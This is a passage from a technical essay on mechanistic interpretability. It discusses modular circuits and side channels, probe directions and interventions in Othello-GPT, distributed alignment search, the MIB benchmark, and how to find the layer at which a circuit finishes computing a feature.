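| The keys | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The key | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The key to the cabinets | −1 | 1 | −1 |

"The keys" and "The keys to the cabinet" have the same $s$ but different values of $L$, so $L$ depends on the rest of the input even when $s$ is fixed. The model still picks the right verb for all four prompts, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this dependence.

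The side channel is even harder to see if the researcher uses only short prompts, because $s$ and $n$ always agree in them and $L = 3s$ fits every one of them perfectly. Intervening on $s$ reveals the mistake. Setting $s$ to −1 in "The keys" gives $L = -1$, where the researcher's formula predicts −3. Setting $s$ to −2, a value the model never produces itself, gives $L = -3$, the same as for "The key". The formula still fails, since it predicts −6, but a researcher who checked only whether a large enough change to $s$ makes the model behave as it does for a singular subject would miss the side channel.

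This example also shows why combining results is hard. An account of the downstream circuit based on short prompts will be wrong for the longer ones, even if the account of the upstream circuit is perfect. The two accounts also have to cover the same range of values. Suppose the upstream circuit writes $s = 0.2$ for "The committee", which some people treat as plural. Someone who has studied the downstream circuit only at $s = 1$ and $s = -1$ doesn't know what it will do at 0.2.

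### Is the Othello board a screen?

The rules of Othello would allow a perfect screen, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, seen from the side of the player about to move. Othello-GPT's computation may or may not depend on the board alone.

The best evidence that it does, at least roughly, comes from interventions. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and pushed the residual stream along a probe direction to change the colour of one disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. If a strong side channel still carried the original board, the network should have kept predicting many of the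 old moves.

However, they pushed at every layer and multiplied the direction by a scaling factor, which might overpower a weaker side channel, as with $s = -2$ above. So the experiment is strong evidence that the board directions are a main route to the output, but weaker evidence that they are the only route.

A result from the same work suggests that there is another route to the legal moves. If the network computed the board and then used it to choose moves, the board should be ready first. To check, Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which applying the unembedding gave exactly the legal moves as the top predictions. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. The researchers suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most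 of those are legal, a simpler circuit may do without the full board, perhaps by combining "this square is empty" with something like "this square is surrounded by my discs".

This doesn't prove there is a side channel. Requiring all 64 squares is strict, since a single move depends on only a few of them, although the researchers saw similar trends with more lenient versions. The "empty" directions are part of the board, so a shortcut that read just those would become a side channel only if it worked out "surrounded by my discs" straight from the moves, without reading the colours at the interface. The board circuit also seems to stay in use, since interventions on 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average error of 0.112. My toy formula $L = 2s + n$, with two routes that usually agree, may be a fair picture of this.

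### Other meanings of "modular"

Researchers also call networks modular for reasons that have little to do with interfaces. One is that the weights form clusters, meaning that the neurons divide into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Othello-GPT could have a clean interface without such clusters, since all its heads and neurons could help to write the board. A network with well-separated clusters could also lack a clean interface, since the clusters might exchange a vector that nobody can interpret.

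"Modular" can also mean that the network reuses a subnetwork across tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) lists clustering and pruning among earlier methods for finding task-specific subnetworks, and compares such subnetworks between tasks. Reuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity in Nanda's sense. A circuit can end at an interpretable feature that only one other circuit uses, and a subnetwork can serve many tasks without producing anything interpretable along the way.

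Parameter decomposition gives the word a third meaning. It rewrites a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that the network uses only a few of them on any one input. Each piece is supposed to be a separate mechanism, which might occupy a small part of one head, stretch across several layers, or even run all the way from tokens to logits. The boundaries between pieces therefore don't have to fall at interpretable activations, although a good decomposition could make modular circuits easier to find.

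### Combining circuits for string operations

Mondorf and colleagues come closest to testing whether circuits compose. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols according to an instruction, and then looked for a circuit for each of ten operations. Six of these act on a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
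| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings and either join them or discard one. To find each circuit, the researchers learned a mask over individual entries in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, training it to keep few entries while matching the full model's output. They replaced entries outside the mask with their average values. On four small transformers compiled from known programs, this procedure recovered every neuron of the correct circuit.

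Some circuits could perform another circuit's task. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the copy circuit could not repeat them. The copy circuit was also the smallest, and most of it was contained in the others, as one would expect if the other operations used copying as a step. But overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of whether they could perform each other's tasks. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, yet they did comparatively badly on one another's tasks.

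Two circuits can be merged by keeping every entry that belongs to either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but their union did so with 78 per cent accuracy. The union of swap and reverse reached 33 per cent on shift, but it scored only 45 per cent on reverse, compared with 96 per cent for the reverse circuit alone.

Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. The result is suggestive, but the union's size could also explain it. The full model can already perform echo, and a union includes more of that model than either circuit alone. Adding an equally large random set of entries to the repeat circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

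In either case, the result provides little evidence for or against modularity in Nanda's sense. All ten circuits are end-to-end, running from the instruction to the finished string, and merging two of them does not feed the result of one into the other. Nested instructions, which were included in the model's training data, would make a better test. For "reverse echo A B C D", one could look for an activation that encodes A B C D D, edit it, and see whether the model reverses the edited string.

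### Reuse without specificity

Language models reuse many of their components, though perhaps not in an interesting way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures reuse in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every node by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

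The specificity gap in the table is the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating the other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit reduces its accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that lies in the task circuit | Specificity gap |
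|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

This casts doubt on the common inference that tasks with shared components also share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78 per cent of its heads with a circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks could share an algorithm, or most tasks could simply need those heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes a related problem with its own experiments. Both of its tasks end in a yes-or-no answer, so a component that helps with both may be combining evidence or may just be handling the answer. It advises against assuming either that components are reused in a new setting or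 that they aren't.

The scoring method also made a surprisingly large difference. With attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined members, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

None of this refutes modularity in Nanda's sense. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and can write many features along different directions, so circuits with separate interfaces could share the whole layer. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also reports differences between prompts that high reuse of heads and layers can hide.

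Low reuse of neurons is also compatible with a stable interface, because different neurons could write the same feature along the same direction on different examples. The recurring neurons are a small percentage of a circuit, but there are still many of them. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so an example's circuit has at least 22,900, and 3.9 per cent of that is about 900. Ablating the recurring neurons usually did substantial damage, except on the indirect-object task.

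A smaller experiment with sparse autoencoder features is more worrying for Nanda's hopes, because features are the natural candidates for an interface. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of these features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. If the model solved each task by passing a few fixed features between circuits, we might expect more of them to recur. But the experiment covered only one model, the autoencoder may not have found the features the model uses, and a handful of important features would hardly affect results computed over the top 10 per cent.

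### One reader or many

Low specificity may even be a sign of good modularity. A program calls its most useful functions from many places, so deleting one breaks many features at once. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, may be an example. Suppose a prompt contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. At the position of "Smith", a previous-token head records that the preceding token was "Mary". At the second "Mary", an induction head uses this record to attend to "Smith" and predict it as the next token.

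Nanda describes two ways this pair might work. The previous-token head might write its output in an encoding that only the induction head reads. Or it might write to a shared part of the residual stream that records the previous token and that many heads read. In 2023 he guessed it was the shared version, but he didn't think anyone had checked.

The shared version is the more useful kind of module, because working out what the previous-token head writes tells researchers something about every circuit that reads it. But the private version can satisfy the screening-off condition just as well, since the message may be the only thing that passes between the two heads. If researchers can decode the message, they can split the circuit there into two modular circuits, though they gain little because the first never occurs without the second. If they can't decode it, they have to study the pair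 as a unit.

The number of circuits that use an attention head does not determine whether any of them is modular. The head might attend to one place and copy several kinds of information from it, each used by a different circuit. Each kind could have its own clean interface, even though ablating the head would damage every circuit. To test for separate interfaces, an experimenter would have to change one direction in the head's output at a time and see which later components respond.

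### Why there is no flip calculator

A programmer writing Othello would probably include a function that takes the current board and a move and returns the discs to flip. According to a comment on a 2024 report that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", the network cannot contain a module that does the same.

To compute which discs flip at move 20, the function needs the colours after move 19. Those depend on which discs flipped at move 19, and so on back to the start of the game, so the function needs its own earlier outputs as input. It has the same limit as a board updated move by move, because no component can read what its own layer writes at earlier positions.

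So whatever the network uses from earlier positions must be, in the comment's terms, only partly computed. In Othello-GPT this seems to mean guesses that are probably right. The comment also considers a network that instead finishes one half of the board before the other, but this would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half. Its author acknowledges that there may be other schemes.

The argument seems right about a single, exact calculator at a fixed depth. It does not rule out several approximate calculators in successive layers, each working from the rougher board from the layers below. It does not rule out a feature for flipped discs either. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to read which discs the latest move had flipped, and their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, peaked at 97 out of 100. The network also uses this information. When the researchers subtracted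 the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the predictions moved towards those for the board on which it had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the change.

The larger circuit, from moves to board, also still counts as a module. Nanda's definition concerns only where a circuit starts and ends, so the inside can be untidy. A reply to the same report compares the network to a fast adding circuit in a computer chip, which adds correctly even though each part performs one trivial logical operation that doesn't look like addition. Researchers who expect to find functions like those a programmer would write may miss the modules Othello-GPT does have.

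The limit also applies only to a single pass through the network. A language model can write an intermediate result into its text and read it back as a token at the next step. Othello-GPT can't do this because its tokens record only where each player moved, not which discs flipped.

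## Finding the direction that two circuits share

To split a network into modular circuits, researchers have to find the interface, which is the direction that one circuit writes its result to and another reads from. Nanda describes two ways to find it. One is to look for a neuron or an attention pattern whose meaning is already clear. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own input alone, so neurons are natural places for separate features, but superposition makes it unlikely that every useful feature has its own neuron. The other way is to train a probe, which can find a direction at any angle but can also find a slightly wrong one. In Othello-GPT, Nanda worked out what to train the probe on by looking at a neuron.

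### The neuron that suggested the answer

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which made the square C0 illegal instead of legal. (He numbers columns and layers from zero.) He reran the model on the altered game many times, each time restoring one neuron to its value from the original game. Restoring neuron 1393 in layer 5 of the eight-layer model reversed 75 per cent of the change in C0's logit.

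To see what this neuron responds to, he looked at the 30 positions, out of 3,000, where it was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, while others had the colours reversed. In all of them, the opponent held D1 and the player about to move held E2. If C0 is empty, the player can legally move there, because a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1.

The neuron would make a poor interface. Nearly all its highest activations occurred at positions with this diagonal, but its activation was negative at many other positions that had it. The neuron also slightly raises the logit of D1, which makes little sense if D1 is already full. But the neuron did suggest that the network sorts discs by owner instead of by colour.

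### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. The best non-linear probe, with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

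The poor score on the untrained copy shows that the non-linear probe was not computing the whole board from the moves. It could still have been doing a small calculation on simpler features. Nanda says Chris Olah had predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. Wattenberg expected the representation itself to be non-linear.

Nanda's guess is that the probe combined two features, who owns the disc and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour $c$, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product $mt$:

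| Turn | $t$ | Owner of the disc | $m$ | Colour, $c = mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | Black | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | 1 | White | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | White | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | Black | −1 | 1 (black) |

No linear readout of $m$ and $t$ gets all four rows right. It would have to be positive at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and so at their midpoint $(0, 0)$, but negative at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which have the same midpoint. For example, if a black disc sits untouched for ten moves, its coordinate along the "mine" direction changes sign ten times, so a linear probe for "black" can't rely on the sign of that coordinate.

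This also explains the linear probes' poor accuracy. In an average position, about half the squares are filled, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75 per cent of the time. When Nanda and colleagues trained their own linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, the best was right 75.0 per cent of the time.

A non-linear probe has no such trouble. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, then

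$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - t) - 1$$

so two hidden units are enough to recover the colour.

Nanda first trained one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both were highly accurate, and their colour directions were nearly opposite, as one would expect if a single direction encodes ownership. Nanda and colleagues later trained one probe on all turns with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and it reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found almost the same gap in a network they trained themselves, with 75.8 per cent accuracy for the old labels and 99.5 per cent for the new ones.

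Whether a representation is linear depends on which feature it is taken to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing gravity. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher picked the wrong variable.

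### Two directions from three scores

The probe has three rows for each square, $r_E$ for empty, $r_M$ for mine and $r_Y$ for yours. Adding the same vector to all three leaves the softmax unchanged, so only the differences between rows matter, and two directions are enough to describe them. Nanda used

$$d_{\text{mine}} = r_M - r_Y, \qquad d_{\text{blank}} = r_E - \tfrac{1}{2}(r_M + r_Y)$$

and scaled each to length one.

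The "mine" direction is well founded because, before rescaling, the projection of the stream onto it is exactly the logarithm of the odds the probe gives to "mine" over "yours". The "blank" direction is more of a compromise, and Nanda says it isn't very principled. Suppose the scores for a square are 2 for empty, 5 for mine and −5 for yours. The probe is confident that the disc is mine, but the blank reading is $2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 5) = 2$, and a positive reading suggests an empty square. This happens because the formula averages the two colour scores, whereas the softmax depends mostly on the higher one. A separate probe trained only to distinguish empty squares from filled ones would avoid the problem.

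### How accurate probes go wrong

A probe learns to use anything in the stream that helps predict its label, including features other than the one the researcher wants. In Othello, a player can fill a corner only by trapping a disc next to it, so whenever the corner is filled, at least one of its three neighbours is too. A probe for "the corner is blank" may therefore include some of the neighbours' "blank" directions. Nanda suspects that the network keeps these features separate, because this makes complicated computations easier, but the probe's training doesn't require it to separate them.

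Features that never vary in the relevant context cause a different problem, because adding their directions to a probe changes the probe's direction without making it less accurate. For example, whether a disc is mine or yours matters only on filled squares, where the coordinate for "this square is blank" should be roughly constant. Adding some of the blank direction to a mine-or-yours probe would then shift every reading by about the same amount, which a constant term can cancel.

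*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls the unwanted part dead weight. A direction is dead weight for a probe if the probe puts a large weight on it even though changing it hardly affects the network's behaviour. The paper argues that probes trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favour such features. Nanda also suggests a heavy penalty, and requiring the directions for different squares to be perpendicular. But the second remedy would introduce a new error if some of those directions do overlap in the network.

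The clearest example of a misleading probe in Othello-GPT is Nanda's "blank" probe, which he trained on activations after layer 6, the seventh of eight layers. He used it to examine the layer 4 neurons whose activations varied most. Many of them seemed to write mainly to the blank direction of a single square, as if each neuron computed whether that square was empty.

This was odd because there was no obvious reason for layer 4 to compute the empty squares again. Finding them is easy, since attention heads can look up the earlier moves straight away. Nanda and colleagues later found that a probe just after the first layer's heads could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

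Nanda attributes this to the probe having partly learned the network's own predictions. By layer 6 the network has already written much of its prediction into the stream, and only an empty square can be a legal move. A high logit for a square is therefore strong evidence that the square is empty, so the probe learned to point partly along the unembedding. The neurons matched the unembedding more closely than they matched the probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). They were probably helping to predict legal moves.

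But some of the overlap may be real. A filled square is never a legal move, so the network would benefit from writing "blank" partly along that square's unembedding direction, which would raise the square's logit directly. A probe trained earlier in the network would help distinguish real overlap from leakage, because less of the prediction is present there to leak into the probe.

### A worked example

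Suppose the true direction for "this square is blank" is $d = (1, 0)$. An attention head writes 1 along $d$ if the square is blank and −1 if it is filled. A later neuron writes 3 along the second axis if the square is a legal move, and nothing otherwise. The probe has learned $p = (0.7, 0.7)$, which has a cosine of about 0.7 with $d$.

| Square | Head writes | Neuron writes | Head's share of the reading | Neuron's share | Probe reading |
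|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty and legal | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Empty but not legal | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Filled | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

The probe's reading is positive for both kinds of empty square and negative for the filled one, so the probe is always right. But for a legal square, direct attribution assigns 2.1 of the 2.8 reading, or 75 per cent, to the neuron. The neuron contributes nothing along the true direction, so someone looking for the circuit that computes "blank" would start with the wrong component.

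Comparing attributions on legal and illegal empty squares is a better way to find the mistake than testing the probe on more games. If a component receives attribution only on the legal ones, it probably computes something other than emptiness. More games would not reveal the mistake, because a legal square is always empty. If the head's output were noisy, training would even favour $p$ over $d$, since legality is extra evidence of emptiness.

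### Changing the coordinate

Researchers can't distinguish $p$ from $d$ by accuracy alone, so they also change the coordinate along the direction and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. In his first attempts, Nanda negated the stream's coordinate along a square's "mine" direction after layer 4 and multiplied the result by a hand-chosen scale between 0 and 16. Plain negation worked on the first game he tried. In other cases he had to adjust the scale or edit layer 3 instead, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker effect. He considered these case studies the weakest part of his investigation.

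The 1,000-game experiment by Nanda and colleagues was the systematic version of this, with a benchmark design from Li and colleagues. At each layer, the researchers replaced the stream $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the probe direction for the square's new state and $\alpha$ is the scaling factor.

The average error of 0.10 for flipped discs counts each wrong move twice. The researchers checked only as many top predictions as there were legal moves, so every illegal move among them also leaves out a legal one. An average of 0.10 over 1,000 positions therefore means about 50 wrong moves, and at least 95 per cent of the positions had none. Without the intervention, the average of 2.72 means about 1.4 wrong moves per position.

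Li and colleagues had used a more complicated method. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the output of their non-linear probe matched the target board, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards. Nanda and colleagues give this method's average error for flipped discs as 0.12, so adding one vector works about as well. The simpler result is also easier to trust, because gradient descent can move the stream in any of 512 dimensions and might change the predictions in ways that have little to do with the board. But Li and colleagues did show that their edits work on boards that legal play can never reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves. The average error on those boards was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

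Hazineh and colleagues found a case where a probe is accurate but the intervention fails. They gave the network a game with one of two possible last moves, then edited a single layer so that the probe's output matched the board that the other move would have produced. In the middle layers, this made the logits resemble those for the other move, especially early in the game. In the last two layers, it had no visible effect, even though the probe was about as accurate there as in any other layer. They suggest that the network has already used the board by then, so the information is still in the stream but nothing later depends on it.

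### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit can succeed even when the direction isn't exactly right. In the worked example, suppose that later components read only the first coordinate. For the empty, legal square, negating the reading along $p$ moves the stream from $(1, 3)$ to about $(-3, -1)$. Those components then treat the square as filled, as they would if the researcher had found $d$. For the empty square that isn't legal, negation moves the stream from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0, -1)$, where the first coordinate indicates neither empty nor filled. Doubling the scale moves it to about $(-0.5, -1.5)$, and the edit works.

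A push of size $\alpha$ along a probe direction at angle $\theta$ to the true one changes the true coordinate by $\alpha \cos\theta$. If the cosine is 0.7, a push about 1.4 times as large along the probe changes the true coordinate as much as a push along the true direction would, but it also disturbs whatever else lies along the probe. Researchers who are free to choose $\alpha$ can therefore learn little about the angle from a good result. They would learn more by repeating the push with the same $\alpha$ along nearby directions.

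Nanda and colleagues also report that the network changed its predictions only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers survives a single edit, or that later components undo it. Editing every layer can overcome both effects, just as it can overcome a side channel.

A failed edit is also ambiguous, because an edit can fail even when the researcher has chosen a good direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that the three factors in its title determine how strongly a direction affects a language model's output, and that a low value of any one can greatly weaken the effect. It also finds that interventions mostly promote outputs the context already supports.

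### Reading and writing

A direction can be good for reading a feature but bad for changing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites work by Galeone and colleagues, which found that the directions that best detect concepts in language models are nearly perpendicular to those that best steer the models.

Overlapping features can produce a milder version of this. Suppose a network writes "blank" along $u = (1, 0)$ and another feature along $v = (0.7, 0.7)$. Projecting the stream onto $u$ mixes the two, because $u \cdot v = 0.7$. To measure "blank" alone, a probe needs a direction such as $r = (1, -1)$, for which $r \cdot u = 1$ and $r \cdot v = 0$. The cosine between $r$ and $u$ is about 0.7, but neither direction is mistaken here, because the network writes along $u$ and the best linear reader uses $r$.

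A complete description of an interface may therefore need two directions for each feature. Researchers would use $r$ to trace a reading back to the components that produced it, and $u$ to change the feature without disturbing its neighbour. In Othello-GPT, the probe directions worked well enough for both purposes, perhaps because the board's features fit into the residual stream with little overlap.

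### Learning a direction by swapping

Instead of training a probe and testing it afterwards, researchers can train the direction on the intervention itself. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be following and picks one of its variables. It then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and swaps the coordinate along a candidate direction. For a direction $a$ of length one, the edited activation is

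$$b' = b + (a \cdot s - a \cdot b)\,a$$

where $b$ and $s$ are the activations from the base and the source. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this form to study grammar. Everything perpendicular to $a$ stays as it was in the base run. Training adjusts $a$ until the network's output after the swap matches what the algorithm would produce with the source's value for that variable.

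A swap has no scaling factor that could mask an error in the direction. Suppose the base is the empty but illegal square from the worked example, $(1, 0)$, and the source is a filled square, $(-1, 0)$. Swapping along $d$ correctly gives $(-1, 0)$. Swapping along $p$ gives about $(0, -1)$, so a component that reads the first coordinate no longer gets information about whether the square is filled. The researcher needs to test varied pairs, because with the empty and legal square as the base, swapping along $p$ gives about $(-1.5, 0.5)$, which would be read as a filled square.

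Swaps can also put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. In that last case, swapping along the true direction gives $(-1, 3)$, a filled square where it is legal to play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about edits that produce unnatural activations like this. Another weakness of DAS is that it rewards any direction that gives the right output, so it could find one that the network doesn't normally use for that variable.

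The researcher also has to propose an algorithm first. Among the method's variants, Boundless DAS learns how many dimensions the variable occupies, and HyperDAS learns where in the network to look. The researcher still has to supply the variable, which was the hard part in Othello.

### A benchmark for finding variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on language models. One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds where a model stores a given variable. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. In two-digit addition, for example, the variable might be the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, a correct swap should change the answer from 42 to 32.

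The swaps can also separate variables that usually vary together. In a multiple-choice question, a model might first find the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. If the source question has its answer in a different position and uses different letters, swapping the position should produce the base question's letter for the new position, while swapping the letter should produce the source's letter.

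All the methods in the table work on the residual stream. DAS learns new directions, while the next three methods learn which items to select from a fixed set. The last method swaps the entire vector. The first two columns are for Gemma-2 2B and the third is for Llama-3.1 8B. Each score is an average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
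|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Single entries of the vector | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Whole vector | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS does best and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than the vector's own entries. This is broadly right, but DAS does not always do best. On grade-school science questions, for instance, selecting single entries in Gemma's best layer transferred the answer 99 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for DAS.

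As they point out, the overall result isn't surprising, because DAS is the only method that uses the proposed algorithm to shape its directions. The developers of earlier projects had trained the sparse autoencoders without any particular variable in mind. The scores are a good reason to prefer DAS when one knows which variable to look for, but they are weaker evidence against using an autoencoder to discover variables nobody has thought of.

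The benchmark's baselines don't include an ordinary classification probe, the method that worked in Othello. Its results therefore can't show how much worse a researcher would do by training such a probe, which takes little compute, and testing it afterwards.

No method did well on the carried 1. Scores were at chance for Gemma and only slightly better for Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly. A third possibility is that they linearly encode a slightly different variable. Othello-GPT encoded the board this way, so linear probes for black and white did badly on it.

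## Locating the layer where a circuit ends

To choose which components to study, researchers need both the feature's direction and the end point, the depth at which the upstream circuit has finished computing the feature. The direction alone isn't enough because dozens of heads and thousands of neurons may add something along it. Components beyond the end point play no part in computing the feature, while those before it can read only an unfinished version.

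The usual method is to train linear probes on the residual stream at the embedding and after every attention block and MLP layer, which makes 17 probes for an eight-layer transformer. The researcher then plots the probes' accuracy on new data against depth. The circuit ends at the first point after which accuracy stops rising.

### Choosing a tolerance

Accuracy seldom stops rising all at once, so "stops rising" needs a rule. If $A_\ell$ is the accuracy at point $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, a simple rule is

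$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : A_\ell \ge \max_k A_k - \varepsilon\}$$

In words, the end point is the first point whose accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best accuracy anywhere. Here are some invented figures for a network with four layers:

| Layer | After attention | After MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% |

With no tolerance, the end point is the attention block of layer 4. A tolerance of half a point moves it back to the MLP of layer 3, two points to the attention block of layer 3, and five points to the MLP of layer 2.

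The same thing happens with real data. Hazineh and colleagues give these accuracies for linear probes that classify each square as mine, yours or empty:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The board is complete at layer 6 with a tolerance of 0.1 points, at layer 5 with 0.5 points, and at layer 4 with 1.5 points. The rise in accuracy from 98.3 per cent at layer 4 to 99.5 per cent at layer 6 removes about 70 per cent of the errors. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probe would read the whole board correctly in about 33 per cent of positions at layer 4 and 73 per cent at layer 6. They aren't independent, but a researcher who needs the whole board to be read correctly should still choose a smaller tolerance than one who only needs a typical square to be right.

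A tolerance can also be too small, because a probe's accuracy varies slightly between training runs. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the layer with the highest accuracy in one language model changed with the random seed.

Comparisons between papers can also be off by one layer. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies within 0.1 points of those above, but they label the first one $x^0$, defined as the stream before any layer has run. At that depth the stream contains only the latest move and its number. Guessing each square's most likely state from the move number is right only 61.8 per cent of the time, so their 90.9 per cent must come from after the first layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that accuracy exceeds 99 per cent from the end of layer four, which is the fifth layer if the numbering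 starts at zero.

### Earlier uses of layerwise probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio found that the classes a network had to distinguish became steadily easier to separate with depth. They attributed this to training, which forces the classes apart at the last layer. So probe accuracy for a network's own output may not plateau before the last layer. But the network may finish computing an intermediate feature early, and it need not keep that feature readable after using it.

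Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used depth to put features in order. They studied BERT, an early language model, with probes that could draw on all layers up to a given one, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

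This is an average over the layers where the score improves, so it comes well before the end point. Applying the formula to the Othello accuracies above, starting from layer 1, gives 3.0, although accuracy keeps rising until layer 6. The expected layer is useful for comparing features, but using it as the end point would leave out part of the circuit.

### Two features in a smaller Othello model

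The circuits for two features in the same network can end at very different points. In *othello gpt 0*, Wong (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with about 6 million parameters on a 6×6 version of Othello. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.03 per cent of the time. Wong then fitted probes at all 17 points in the network.

The probe for empty squares was almost perfect right after the first attention block and 99.99 per cent accurate after the second. The probe distinguishing "theirs" from "mine" on filled squares peaked much later, as expected, because colours are much harder to work out than empty squares. Its accuracy reached 99.1 per cent after the attention block of layer 5 (the sixth layer in Wong's numbering) and then declined.

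Probing between attention and the MLP matters here because Wong would have missed the peak with probes only at the ends of layers. Those probes also could not have shown that the attention block was still making the board more readable and that the MLP after it made the board less readable.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, divided layers more finely still. They trained more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models, at eight places in each layer, and found that the best depth depends on which place one probes. For language models, a good fixed choice was the normalised stream just before the MLP, 60 per cent of the way through the network. This is the MLP's input, which is a reason to probe there when looking for an interface. But they wanted the best input for a classifier, and they averaged activations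 over all the tokens in a text, so their best layer is not necessarily where a circuit ends.

### One probe or many

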